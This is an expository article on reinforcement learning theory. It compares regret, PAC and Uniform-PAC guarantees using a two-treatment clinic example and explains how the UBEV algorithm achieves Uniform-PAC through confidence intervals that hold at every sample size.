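# Uniform-PAC guarantees and policy certificates: what can be promised about single episodes in reinforcement learning

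## What do regret and PAC bounds count when an agent learns in episodes?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is not told which actions are correct. It takes an action, receives a reward, and then acts again in a new situation. In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent learns over rounds of fixed length, called episodes, such as a game, a customer call or the treatment of one patient. After each episode the environment returns to its start, and the agent may change how it acts before the next one.

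An agent that learns in episodes will have some poor ones, because it often cannot find out that an action is bad without trying it. Two older kinds of guarantee, regret bounds and PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, limit the damage over a long run. Two newer kinds build on these and concern single episodes. Uniform-PAC guarantees limit the number of bad episodes at every level of badness at once, and policy certificates are figures the algorithm gives before an episode for how good or bad that episode can be.

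### The episodic setting

The usual model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, or MDP, with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. In *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017), each episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state, the action and the step number, and the agent does not know them in advance. The episode ends after H steps.

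A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state and step. Its return, ρ(π), is the expected sum of rewards in an episode. Anyone who knew the MDP could compute the return backwards from the last step: the value of a state is the expected reward of the action that the policy takes there, plus the average value of the states that may come next. The same calculation with the best action in every state yields the optimal return, ρ*. If the agent plays policy π_k in episode k, its optimality gap in that episode is

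Δ_k = ρ* − ρ(π_k).

No return can exceed H, so the gap always lies between 0 and H.

A clinic with two treatments gives the smallest useful example. Each patient is an episode of one step, all patients are alike, and the reward is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. Treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and treatment 2 with probability 0.5. The clinic does not know these numbers. A policy here is just a choice of treatment, with a return of 0.7 or 0.5, so a patient on treatment 1 has a gap of 0 and a patient on treatment 2 has a gap of 0.2. (Statisticians call a problem with one state and one step a bandit.)

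The clinic sees only whether each patient recovers, not the 0.2 gap between the treatments. One outcome doesn't show which treatment is better, because half the patients on the worse treatment recover and three in ten on the better one do not. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) starts from this difficulty. The agent sees only the realised reward, which is one noisy sample of the return, so an observer cannot tell whether the current policy is good. The gap also depends on ρ*, the return of an optimal policy, which the agent may never have played.

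### Regret

Regret is the sum of the gaps over the first T episodes:

R(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T.

In the clinic, regret is 0.2 times the number of patients who receive treatment 2. If 50 of the first 1,000 patients receive it, the regret is 10, which means that on average ten fewer patients recover than if all 1,000 had received treatment 1.

Regret is random, since the agent's choices depend on how earlier patients happened to fare. A bound on *expected regret* limits its average over all possible runs. A bound on *high-probability regret* says that R(T) stays below a stated figure with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability that the user picks. In the stronger, uniform version, this holds for all T together. The two kinds of bound can differ greatly. Suppose a rule keeps regret below 10 in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it starts unluckily and gives everyone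 treatment 2 for ever. It has an excellent high-probability bound at δ = 0.01, but its expected regret is at least 0.01 × 0.2 × T, which is 2,000 lost recoveries after a million patients and keeps growing.

According to Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAH³T) on every MDP once T is at least SAH, and an existing algorithm matches that rate up to logarithmic factors. With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions, H = 10 steps per episode and T = 50,000 episodes, regret at this rate is about 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is an average gap of 1 out of a possible 10 per episode. The same average could come from 50,000 episodes that each fall one point short, or from 5,000 that each fall ten points short and 45,000 with no gap.

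### Two meanings of PAC

A PAC bound limits the number of episodes with large gaps, rather than the sum of the gaps. An episode is an ε-mistake if its gap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε, and N_ε is the number of ε-mistakes over an infinite run. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays below a bound that is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) and does not depend on the number of episodes T. In the clinic example, treatment 2 has a gap of 0.2, so every patient who receives it counts as an ε-mistake at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.3.

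An ordinary clinical trial meets this definition. Suppose the clinic chooses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, gives each treatment to 600 patients, and from then on uses whichever did better. If the true success rates differ by more than 0.1, the chance of picking the wrong treatment is at most exp(−600 × 0.1²/2), just under 0.05, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value). So with 95% probability there are at most 600 mistakes, the trial patients who got the worse treatment. If the rates differ by 0.1 or less, neither choice counts as a mistake. Halving ε to 0.05 requires 2,400 patients per treatment, and this growth with 1/ε² is typical of PAC bounds in larger problems too.

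PAC can also mean a guarantee that the agent will have a good policy at the end of learning. In the same trial, this would mean that after 1,200 patients the clinic can, with 95% probability, name a treatment within 0.1 of the best. The guarantee does not cover how well those 1,200 patients were treated. Dann and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, call the two kinds of guarantee "mistake-style" and "supervised-learning style". Researchers have not settled on one. Chi and colleagues use PAC for the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines (ε, δ)-PAC by the policy that the algorithm outputs, then a few lines later defines Uniform-PAC by counting bad episodes. Because Uniform-PAC extends the mistake count, PAC has the mistake-style meaning here.

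The mistake count goes back to Kakade's (2003) doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. Kakade defined the sample complexity of exploration as the number of time steps at which an agent fails to act near-optimally, and proved a bound on it that does not grow with the length of the run. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, based their definition of a "PAC-MDP" algorithm on this count. They point out that the original PAC model, which Leslie Valiant proposed for supervised learning in 1984, requires the learner to make all its mistakes before it gives an answer. Their definition does not limit when the agent acts poorly, or how poorly it acts when it does. If such a bound allows 600 bad episodes, the last one could be number 1,200 or number one million.

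*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), a landmark paper on regret, presents UCRL2, an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. The paper measures regret by subtracting the rewards the agent actually collected from what the best policy would earn on average, so lucky and unlucky rewards directly change the total. Episodic regret sums the gaps in expected return between the best policy and the policies the agent plays, so luck affects it only by changing which policies the agent plays.

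### Optimism, and why performance drops

A fixed-size trial gives 600 patients the worse treatment even when the difference is obvious after 100. Many algorithms with proven bounds instead update their choice as data come in, using confidence intervals. For each treatment, the clinic keeps the observed success rate and an interval around it that shrinks as more patients receive that treatment. With Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% interval after n patients extends √(1.84/n) to either side. *Optimism* means choosing the policy whose interval has the highest upper end.

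Suppose 70 of 100 patients have recovered on treatment 1, and 5 of 10 on treatment 2. The intervals are 0.70 ± 0.14 and 0.50 ± 0.43, with upper ends of 0.84 and 0.93. The optimistic clinic therefore gives the next patient treatment 2, because despite its worse record, there is too little data to rule out that it is better. If the observed recovery rates stay the same, the upper end for treatment 2 falls to 0.83 after seven more patients, and the clinic goes back to treatment 1. After eleven patients on treatment 1, its interval has narrowed enough that treatment 2 again has the higher upper end.

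So the gap in this stretch is 0.2 for seven patients, 0 for the next eleven, and then 0.2 again, because more data made the clinic's next choice worse. The method still works in the long run, since the clinic can prefer the worse treatment only while that treatment's interval is wide, and each wrong choice narrows it. At these rates, the clinic stops choosing treatment 2 permanently after about 47 patients, when the upper end of its interval falls below 0.70. That figure is slightly optimistic, because a 95% interval is reliable for a single look at the data. A clinic that checks the data after every patient needs wider intervals, and how much wider matters a great deal for Uniform-PAC.

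The same principle applies with many states and steps, but the agent has more to keep track of. UCRL2 considers every MDP statistically plausible given the observations so far, and plays a policy nearly optimal for the most rewarding of them. Other algorithms, as Chi and colleagues describe, estimate the value of each action and add a bonus that is larger for actions with few observations. Performance can drop much more steeply than in the clinic. An agent with a policy worth 8 out of 10 may leave it for a region it has never entered, because the data don't yet rule out a full reward at every step there, and then receive no reward. Dann and colleagues report in *Policy Certificates* that such sharp drops are common when an agent begins to explore a new part of the state space, and they see this as one reason reinforcement learning has had limited use in high-stakes fields such as healthcare.

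### The reset between episodes

Episodic bounds assume that every episode starts from the same distribution, whatever the agent did before, so they don't account for harm that outlasts an episode. A failed treatment, for example, leaves the next patient's chances at 0.7 and 0.5. The agent can lose at most H in one episode and HT over T episodes, however badly it plays.

Kakade and Jaksch and colleagues both studied learning without resets, and their work gives an idea of how resets help. Kakade counts mistakes by judging the agent from its current state, so an agent that has entered a bad region makes no further mistakes if it does as well as it can from there. Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy overall, so they must also account for the time it takes to get out of such a region. They define the diameter D of an MDP as the average number of steps the fastest policy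 needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. A single exploratory action can put the agent in a bad part of the MDP that takes up to D steps to leave. D may be arbitrarily large, and they consider a finite D necessary for any interesting regret bound. In the episodic setting, a reset returns the agent to the start after at most H steps, so it doesn't have to find its own way back.

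## What does Uniform-PAC promise that regret and PAC do not?

An algorithm with an excellent regret bound can still play bad policies infinitely often, and one with a PAC bound may never settle on the best policy. Dann and colleagues prove both claims in *Unifying PAC and Regret* by constructing such algorithms. Their constructions are simple enough to try on the clinic from the previous section, where treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and treatment 2 with probability 0.5, so each patient given treatment 2 has a gap of 0.2.

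### Small regret, endless mistakes

The construction starts from any regret bound L(T) that grows without limit, however slowly, and a bad policy with gap Δ. The algorithm plays the bad policy in every episode k where ⌊L(k)/Δ⌋, the whole-number part of L(k)/Δ, differs from ⌊L(k − 1)/Δ⌋, and the best policy in all other episodes. Each bad episode adds Δ to the regret, but the algorithm plays one only when the bound has risen by another Δ, so its regret stays within the bound.

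With L(k) = ln k, the clinic gives treatment 2 whenever the whole-number part of 5 ln k changes. This happens at patients 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 17, and then less and less often, with each bad choice eventually coming at a patient number about 22% higher than the last. In the first million patients the clinic chooses treatment 2 65 times, so its regret is 65 × 0.2 = 13, a little under the bound of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. But the bad choices never stop. The 65th falls on patient 984,610 and the 66th on patient 1,202,605, and by the billionth patient there have been 99. So for any ε below 0.2, an infinite run contains infinitely many ε-mistakes, and no finite PAC bound can hold. With a slower-growing L, the bad choices would be further apart but would still never stop.

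Small regret doesn't limit how bad individual mistakes are, either, since a few large gaps can add up to the same total as many small ones. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications can produce the same regret as many minor side effects.

The construction is contrived, because an algorithm that gives treatment 1 to everyone except at chosen moments already has the answer built in. It proves that the bound alone cannot exclude this behaviour. Some real algorithms do behave this way, though. UCRL2 and the later UCBVI use confidence intervals that widen with the logarithm of the number of episodes played. If the clinic used such intervals and stopped giving treatment 2, the interval for treatment 2 would widen until its upper end passed the upper end of treatment 1's interval, and the clinic would try treatment 2 again. Dann and colleagues conclude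 that these algorithms try every action in every state infinitely often.

Small expected regret is enough for someone who only wants one good policy at the end. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one can run the algorithm for K episodes and then pick one of the K policies it played, uniformly at random. That policy's expected gap is the expected regret divided by K. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson works out the usual case, where the expected regret is at most C√K. About C²/ε² episodes then bring the expected gap down to ε. For C = 20 and a million episodes, the expected gap is at most 0.02, and by Markov's inequality the chance that the chosen policy has a gap of 0.1 or more is at most one in five. In the clinic with 65 bad choices, a random pick from the first million gives treatment 2 with probability 0.000065. Steier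 describes the link between regret and PAC as running in both directions, which is true when PAC refers to the policy chosen at the end of learning, but not when it refers to the mistake count.

### What a PAC bound leaves open

The opposite failure is easier to see. Suppose treatment 2 is cheaper, and the clinic would give up as much as 0.25 in success rate to use it. The clinic tries each treatment on 10,000 patients, then keeps treatment 2 for good unless treatment 1 did better by at least 0.225. If treatment 1 is more than 0.25 better, the chance that its lead in the trial falls short of 0.225 is below 0.2%, by Hoeffding's inequality. If treatment 2 is better, the chance that the clinic drops it is also below 0.2%. So whatever the two success rates are, the rule is PAC for ε = 0.25, with at most 10,000 mistakes.

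With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the clinic almost certainly keeps treatment 2. The gap of 0.2 is below the tolerance, so giving a patient this treatment never counts as a mistake. Every further million patients still adds 200,000 to the regret, because the clinic has stopped using new data.

Dann and colleagues prove more generally that, for any ε, δ and PAC bound, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some MDP while its regret grows in proportion to T. This behaviour is also common in practice. Many PAC algorithms take ε as an input and deliberately stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. Dann and colleagues list MBIE, MoRMax, UCFH, Delayed Q-learning and Median-PAC among the methods that eventually stop improving. Picking a smaller ε allows many more mistakes, and the algorithm may still stay just within that ε of the best for ever.

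### A bound on the whole curve

Uniform-PAC removes the choice of ε. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC for a failure probability δ if

P(there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ,

where N_ε is the number of ε-mistakes over an infinite run and F is polynomial in all its arguments. In other words, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mistake count stays below F at every tolerance at once.

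Uniform-PAC requires the bounds to hold for all ε at once, which is stronger than satisfying a separate PAC bound at each of many tolerances. Suppose an algorithm satisfies separate PAC bounds at twenty values of ε, each with δ = 0.05. Each bound may fail in 5% of runs, and if the bounds fail in different runs, every run could violate one of the twenty. Under Uniform-PAC with the same δ, all the bounds hold together in at least 95% of runs. The algorithm must also achieve this without being given a target ε.

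The mistake counts can be drawn as a curve, with ε on the horizontal axis from 0 to H and N_ε on the vertical axis. The curve never rises from left to right, because an episode whose gap exceeds 0.5 also has a gap above 0.1. In the clinic example, if n patients receive treatment 2, the curve is flat at height n from 0 to 0.2 and then drops to zero.

A PAC bound limits the height of this curve at one point. Since the curve falls, the bound also limits everything to the right of that point, but to the left the curve may be infinitely high, as it is for the clinic that keeps the cheaper treatment. Regret over the first T episodes is the area under the curve when only those episodes are counted. In the clinic this area is a rectangle n high and 0.2 wide, so the regret is the familiar 0.2 × n. A regret bound limits the area at each T but restricts the curve's shape little. A Uniform-PAC bound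 limits the height of the entire curve.

For example, if the ceiling is F = 100/ε² and H = 1, at most 400 episodes can have a gap above 0.5, at most 2,500 a gap above 0.2 and at most 10,000 a gap above 0.1. If the episodes are sorted from worst to best, the kth worst gap can't exceed 10/√k, so at most 100 episodes can lose the full return of 1. This is useful in the drug example because the ceiling limits severe complications much more tightly than minor side effects.

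In the two-treatment clinic, the ceiling allows at most 2,500 patients in total on treatment 2, so regret can never exceed 500 recoveries, however many patients arrive. If treatment 2's recovery probability were only 0.01 lower than treatment 1's, the ceiling would allow a million patients on it. That is a weak limit on the number of patients, but regret would still be at most 10,000 recoveries.

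### Convergence and regret

Dann and colleagues derive three consequences of the Uniform-PAC guarantee. The definition directly implies one of them, that a Uniform-PAC algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC for every ε, with the same bound F.

The second is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gaps converge to zero. When the ceiling holds, only finitely many episodes have a gap above any given ε, so after the last of them every gap is at most ε. Since this is true for every ε, Δ_k tends to 0. If there are only finitely many policies, as in the clinic, the algorithm eventually plays an optimal policy every time, because we can choose an ε smaller than the smallest nonzero gap, and every gap after the last ε-mistake must then be zero. Neither of the clinics above had this property, although one had tiny regret and the other had a valid PAC bound.

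The third consequence is a regret bound for all T together. Let ε_min be the tolerance at which F reaches T. Then

R(T) ≤ T·ε_min + ∫ F(ε) dε, with the integral running from ε_min to H.

The proof bounds the area under the curve. The first T episodes can't contain more than T mistakes at any tolerance, so the curve stays at or below both T and F. To the left of ε_min, T is the smaller bound, so the area there is at most Tε_min. To the right, F is smaller, so the area is at most the integral of F over that range.

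For F = 100/ε², T = 1,000,000 and H = 1, the two limits meet at ε_min = √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01. The rectangle contributes 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, and the integral contributes 100 × (1/0.01 − 1/1) = 9,900. So regret is at most 19,900, an average gap of about 0.02 per episode. Sorting the episodes by gap gives the same total, with a gap of 1 in each of the worst 100 episodes and a gap of 10/√k in the kth worst after that. A regret bound of 19,900 alone would allow 19,900 episodes with a gap of 1.

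Steier gives a correct formula for the integral, but justifies it by wrongly assuming that each of the F(ε) bad episodes adds at most ε to the regret. By definition, an ε-mistake adds more than ε, and possibly as much as H. At ε = 0.1 the ceiling permits 10,000 mistakes. Steier's reasoning would limit their total regret to 1,000, but the sorted list shows that it can reach 1,900. The proof should instead use a narrow vertical strip of the picture, between ε and ε + dε. Every episode whose gap reaches across the strip adds dε to the area inside it, and adds the rest of its gap in other strips.

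If the Uniform-PAC bound is of order C₁/ε + C₂/ε², then the regret is of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂), with both orders holding up to logarithms. The 1/ε term matters only early on, because its contribution to the regret grows only logarithmically with T. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues apply the same argument to terms of order 1/ε^p, each of which leads to regret of order T^((p−1)/p).

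Converting a Uniform-PAC bound into a regret bound loses almost nothing in the episodic setting. A ceiling of order SAH³/ε² on the mistake counts converts, up to logarithms, to √(SAH³T), the regret rate from the previous section that no algorithm can beat. An algorithm with the best possible mistake counts would therefore need no separate regret analysis. In *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, Wu, He and Gu (2023) bound the mistake counts and use that bound to derive a regret bound that matches earlier results up to logarithms.

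### Why one tolerance gives only T^(2/3)

A single PAC bound can also be turned into a regret bound, but a much worse one. Suppose an algorithm has at most 100/ε² mistakes at one fixed ε, again with H = 1. Nothing limits how bad those mistakes are, so each may cost 1. Nothing makes the remaining episodes better than ε, so each of them may cost ε. The worst case is

100/ε² + (T − 100/ε²)·ε.

A large ε allows a large loss in each ordinary episode, and a small ε allows too many mistakes. For a million episodes, the best compromise is ε ≈ 0.058, which allows about 30,000 mistakes and gives a regret bound of about 86,000. With the same F, the Uniform-PAC bound was 19,900. It is lower because Uniform-PAC also limits the number of mistakes at every other tolerance, so those 30,000 episodes can't all lose 1, and the other 970,000 can't all lose almost 0.058.

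In general, the best choice of ε is of order T^(−1/3), which makes both terms grow as T^(2/3). Dann and colleagues show that this conversion cannot be improved by describing an algorithm that behaves as badly as the formula allows. It plays the worst policy for as long as the bound permits, then plays a policy with gap ε forever. They also show that the T^(2/3) rate applies only near one particular T, of order 1/ε³. If the algorithm tuned for a million episodes runs for a hundred million, its regret can reach about 5.8 million, because the gap of 0.058 persists. Under Uniform-PAC the limit would be 199,900.

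### Expected regret and the meaning of δ

Uniform-PAC rules out a guarantee of sublinear expected regret on every problem, where sublinear means that the regret per episode tends to zero. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret for all T and a finite (ε, δ)-PAC bound at small ε on every bandit with two actions. Every Uniform-PAC algorithm has finite PAC bounds, so its expected regret cannot be sublinear on every such bandit.

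The proof compares two clinics that are hard to tell apart. Treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 in both. Treatment 2 succeeds with probability 0.5 in clinic A and 0.7 in clinic B, so it is the worse choice in A and the better one in B. Suppose an algorithm has a finite PAC bound for some ε below 0.1. Then in clinic A, with probability at least 1 − δ, it must give treatment 2 to at most a fixed number N of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, however many patients arrive.

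In clinic B, the same algorithm responds to any given record as it does in clinic A, because its choices depend only on the record. Outcomes on treatment 1 are equally likely in both clinics. On treatment 2, recovery is more likely in B than in A, and failure is 0.6 times as likely (0.3 instead of 0.5). So any record with at most N patients on treatment 2 is at least 0.6^N times as likely in B as in A. Therefore, with probability at least 0.6^N × (1 − δ), the algorithm in clinic B also gives treatment 2 to at most N patients, and everyone else gets treatment 1, which is worse there. Each of those patients adds 0.1 to the regret, so the expected regret grows in proportion to T.

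To avoid getting stuck with a wrong answer, an algorithm must, with probability 1, keep trying both treatments forever. But in clinic A every trial of treatment 2 is a mistake, so the algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes there.

This conflict may matter little in practice, because the proof only shows that the regret has some positive slope, which can be tiny. For N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the proof gives an average of one lost recovery per 290,000 patients, and for N in the hundreds the loss is negligible. Knowing the end date removes the conflict almost entirely. If the clinic will treat T patients and sets δ = 1/T, the failed runs can add at most δ × T × H = H to the expected regret. Reducing δ also raises the bounds only slowly, since they depend on log(1/δ). By the calculation behind the 600-patient trial in the previous section, making the failure probability a thousand times smaller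 takes about 1,980 patients per treatment, a little over three times as many.

Theorem 1 does change how to read δ, which is a share of whole runs rather than of episodes or time. If a thousand clinics each run a Uniform-PAC algorithm with δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows about 50 of them to settle permanently on the worse treatment, and it places no limit on how badly those 50 do. A failed clinic can't detect its failure from its records. They show a short run of poor results on the better treatment followed by a long run of data on the other, which is a normal pattern for a clinic that has chosen correctly.

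Low expected regret doesn't protect against bad runs either. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that if a bandit algorithm's expected regret grows at the slowest possible rate, logarithmically in the number of trials, its regret must have a very heavy tail, that of a truncated Cauchy distribution. Up to a cut-off, a regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. More exploration makes the tail lighter but increases regret in ordinary runs. Algorithms with either kind of guarantee can therefore have disastrous runs, but a PAC bound caps their probability at an explicit δ.

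### Is it a gold standard?

Dann and colleagues call Uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" of theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning. They argue that it implies both PAC and high-probability regret guarantees, and that the conversion to regret is without loss. They also argue that algorithms built on confidence intervals can usually achieve it with little extra work by switching to intervals that hold at all sample sizes, as their own algorithm, UBEV, does. Wu and colleagues go further and call it the strongest possible performance measure.

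Uniform-PAC works well as a replacement for PAC and high-probability regret. It provably implies both, and the constructions show that neither implies it. The mistake curve also contains information about severity that a single sum can't. Someone choosing between two otherwise similar algorithms has good reason to prefer the one with the Uniform-PAC bound. However, Theorem 1 makes it the wrong guarantee for anyone who cares about the average over all runs and has no end date in mind.

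The guarantee also weakens when the model is only approximately right. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a Uniform-PAC result for problems with approximately linear structure, but it bounds the number of mistakes only for gaps above a threshold that depends on how badly the linear model fits. Below that threshold there is no bound, so convergence to an optimal policy no longer follows.

Uniform-PAC is not the "strongest possible" guarantee. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define one that implies Uniform-PAC and also bounds the gap in each round by a function of the round number. They introduced it because a Uniform-PAC algorithm may still play a very bad policy at some late but finite time. Theorem 1 still applies to their guarantee, since anything that implies Uniform-PAC also excludes sublinear expected regret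 for all T. Dann and Brunskill, two of the three people who proposed Uniform-PAC, had already acknowledged with colleagues in *Policy Certificates* that neither PAC nor Uniform-PAC bounds "tell us when mistakes happen", and they proposed certificates to provide this information.

N_ε counts episodes without regard to their order, so shuffling the episodes of a run does not change the curve. A ceiling of 100/ε² allows the clinic to give treatment 2 to its first 2,500 patients and never again. It also allows the clinic to give treatment 2 to 2,400 patients early on and to another 100 after a million successes with treatment 1. The clinic therefore cannot tell from the bound whether tomorrow's patient will be one of those 100.

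## How does an algorithm achieve Uniform-PAC?

Whether an optimistic clinic is Uniform-PAC depends on how wide its confidence intervals are and what makes them change.

### Why earlier algorithms fail

Letting a PAC algorithm keep learning past its preset ε is not enough to make it Uniform-PAC, as Dann and colleagues explain. Such an algorithm sets its confidence intervals for a finite number of updates, and an infinite run has infinitely many. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about averages, the average of n independent outcomes with standard deviation σ keeps straying from the true mean by about σ√(2 ln ln n / n), however large n becomes. An ordinary 95% interval has a width proportional to 1/√n, so it eventually becomes narrower than that. If the clinic checks such an interval after every patient, the true success rate will eventually fall outside it with probability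 1. When the two treatments are nearly equal, this error can put the upper end of the better treatment's interval below the other's true rate. The clinic then switches to the worse treatment and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

Regret algorithms such as UCRL2 and UCBVI have the opposite problem: the clinic keeps returning to the worse treatment because their intervals widen. The width is of order √(ln T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of observations of the action. The logarithm is needed because looking at the data T times gives T chances of an error. With 100 observations, the width is 0.37 after a million episodes and 0.53 after 10¹².

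Suppose treatment 2 keeps its observed success rate of 0.5. The upper end of its interval rises above 0.7 whenever ln T exceeds 0.04n, and by then treatment 1's interval is so narrow that its width can be ignored. So the clinic gives treatment 2 to about 345 of the first million patients and about 690 of the first 10¹². It never stops trying treatment 2, and does so again each time the total number of patients has grown by another 4%.

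### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The average of 100 outcomes on treatment 2 does not change when more patients receive treatment 1. An interval can become wrong only when its own data change, so opportunities for error should be counted by n instead of T.

The simplest way to do this is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities at all sample sizes. If the interval at sample size n may fail with probability proportional to δ/n², the total stays finite, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a width of order √(ln n / n). Because this width stays fixed until the clinic uses the treatment again, it is already enough for Uniform-PAC. Dann and colleagues write that they knew of no algorithm in their setting that used this approach.

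They chose a tighter interval. Their proof groups the sample sizes into blocks that double in length (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) and bounds the chance of an error anywhere in a block in a single step. By sample size n there have been only about log₂ n blocks. The kth block can therefore have a failure probability proportional to δ/k², which puts 2 ln ln n into the width where the union bound has 2 ln n. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the interval extends

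√((2 ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n)

to either side of the average, once n is at least 3. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no interval that holds at all sample sizes can shrink at a faster rate.

For δ = 0.05 and a single treatment, the widths to either side compare as follows.

| Observations n | Valid for one look | Union bound | Iterated logarithm | √(ln T / n) at T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
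| 100 | 0.136 | 0.259 | 0.280 | 0.526 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0336 | 0.0304 | 0.0526 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00136 | 0.00399 | 0.00317 | 0.00526 |

With these constants, the iterated-logarithm interval is wider than the other time-uniform interval until about 600 observations, because the same width is used for a whole block. At a million observations it is about 20% narrower. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not tight. Replacing T with n makes Uniform-PAC possible, and replacing ln n with ln ln n adds a modest improvement.

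### UBEV line by line

Dann and colleagues built the algorithm UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value") on these intervals. The user gives it a failure probability δ, but no ε or number of episodes.

UBEV keeps three statistics for each combination of state s, action a and step t, which we can call an entry. They are n(s, a, t), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step t; the total reward it received on those occasions; and the number of times each possible next state followed. Each step has its own entries because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so UBEV doesn't use data from step 3 when it plans for step 7.

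Before every episode, UBEV plans backwards from step H to step 1. For each entry it first computes the width of the confidence interval,

φ = √((2 ln ln max(e, n) + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n).

The factor SAH is there because the intervals of all SAH entries must hold together. UBEV then takes two averages from its counts. One is the average reward r̂. The other, V̂, is the average value of the states that followed, using the optimistic values Ṽ that it has just computed for step t + 1. From these it calculates an optimistic value for the action:

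Q(a) = min{1, r̂ + φ} + min{max Ṽ, V̂ + (H − t)φ}.

The first part is an optimistic reward, capped at 1 because no reward can be larger. The second is an optimistic estimate of the total reward after this step. Its bonus is H − t times as large, since up to H − t in reward may still follow, and its cap is the highest estimated value of any next state. If the agent has never tried the action, both caps apply, so UBEV assumes that the action earns the full reward and leads to the state with the highest estimated value.

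In each state, UBEV chooses the action with the highest Q and stores that Q as the state's optimistic value. Once it reaches step 1, it has a complete policy. It plays this policy for one episode, adds the H new observations to its counts, and plans again. Many earlier algorithms replan only when some count has doubled, and only finitely often in total.

With one state and one step, this reduces to the clinic's rule. For δ = 0.05 and an observed rate of 0.5, UBEV stops choosing treatment 2 after about 250 patients. The intervals that were valid for only one look gave 47. A short argument shows that the clinic is now Uniform-PAC. As long as all intervals hold, treatment 1's upper end is at least 0.7, so the clinic can choose treatment 2 only if that treatment's upper end is at least 0.7 too. Treatment 2's observed rate is at most 0.5 + φ, so its upper end is at most 0.5 + 2φ, and φ must be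 at least 0.1. That is impossible after about 1,050 patients on treatment 2, whatever the total number of patients. For two treatments with a gap of g, the limit is the largest n that satisfies

n ≤ (4/g²)(2 ln ln n + 6.6).

This gives about 4,300 patients for a gap of 0.1 and about 470,000 for a gap of 0.01. The clinic doesn't need to know the gap, and one set of intervals gives the limit for every gap.

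In longer episodes, the bonuses add up over the steps. With S = 5, A = 3, H = 10, δ = 0.1 and 100 observations per entry, φ is 0.36, and the bonuses along an episode sum to (10 + 9 + … + 1) × 0.36 ≈ 20, twice the largest possible return. With 10,000 observations per entry, they still sum to about 2.1. Even with five states, UBEV therefore needs a lot of data before its optimistic values are informative.

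### How many mistakes UBEV can make

Dann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ε together, the number of ε-mistakes is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min{1 + εS²A, S},

up to logarithmic factors. According to them, this was the first nontrivial Uniform-PAC bound for any algorithm. When ε is below 1/(S²A), it is of order SAH⁴/ε². For larger ε it can be up to S times as large. The better rate therefore starts at very small gaps: 0.013 out of a possible 10 with five states and three actions, and about 0.000008 with 200 states.

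They also give a lower bound, though they only sketch its proof. For small enough ε, no algorithm can have a PAC bound below the order of SAH³/ε² on every MDP, so no Uniform-PAC bound can be lower either. The proof embeds many small bandit problems in one MDP. The agent faces these bandits in the first half of the episode, and the outcome determines whether it collects a reward of order H in the second half. An action that lowers the expected return by ε changes the chance of this reward by only about ε/H, and detecting a difference that small takes about H²/ε² trials. Because the transition probabilities depend on the step, there are on the order of SAH separate actions to test. If each episode tests about one of them, the agent needs on the order of SAH × H²/ε² episodes.

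UBEV's bound is thus a factor of H above the lower bound at small ε, a gap that the later certificate algorithm ORLC narrows. It converts to a regret bound of H²(√(SAT) + S³A²), up to logarithms. The leading term is √H times the lowest possible rate, or about three times when H = 10. The second term, H²S³A², can matter more. With 200 states, three actions and H = 10, it is 7.2 billion. Regret can never exceed HT, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has played at least 720 million episodes.

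The constants in the proof are also large. For five states, three actions and H = 10, they allow hundreds of millions of episodes with a gap above 1, not counting logarithmic factors. The theorem shows how the mistake count grows with S, A, H and 1/ε, but an operator couldn't use it to predict the number of bad episodes.

### Why the bound holds

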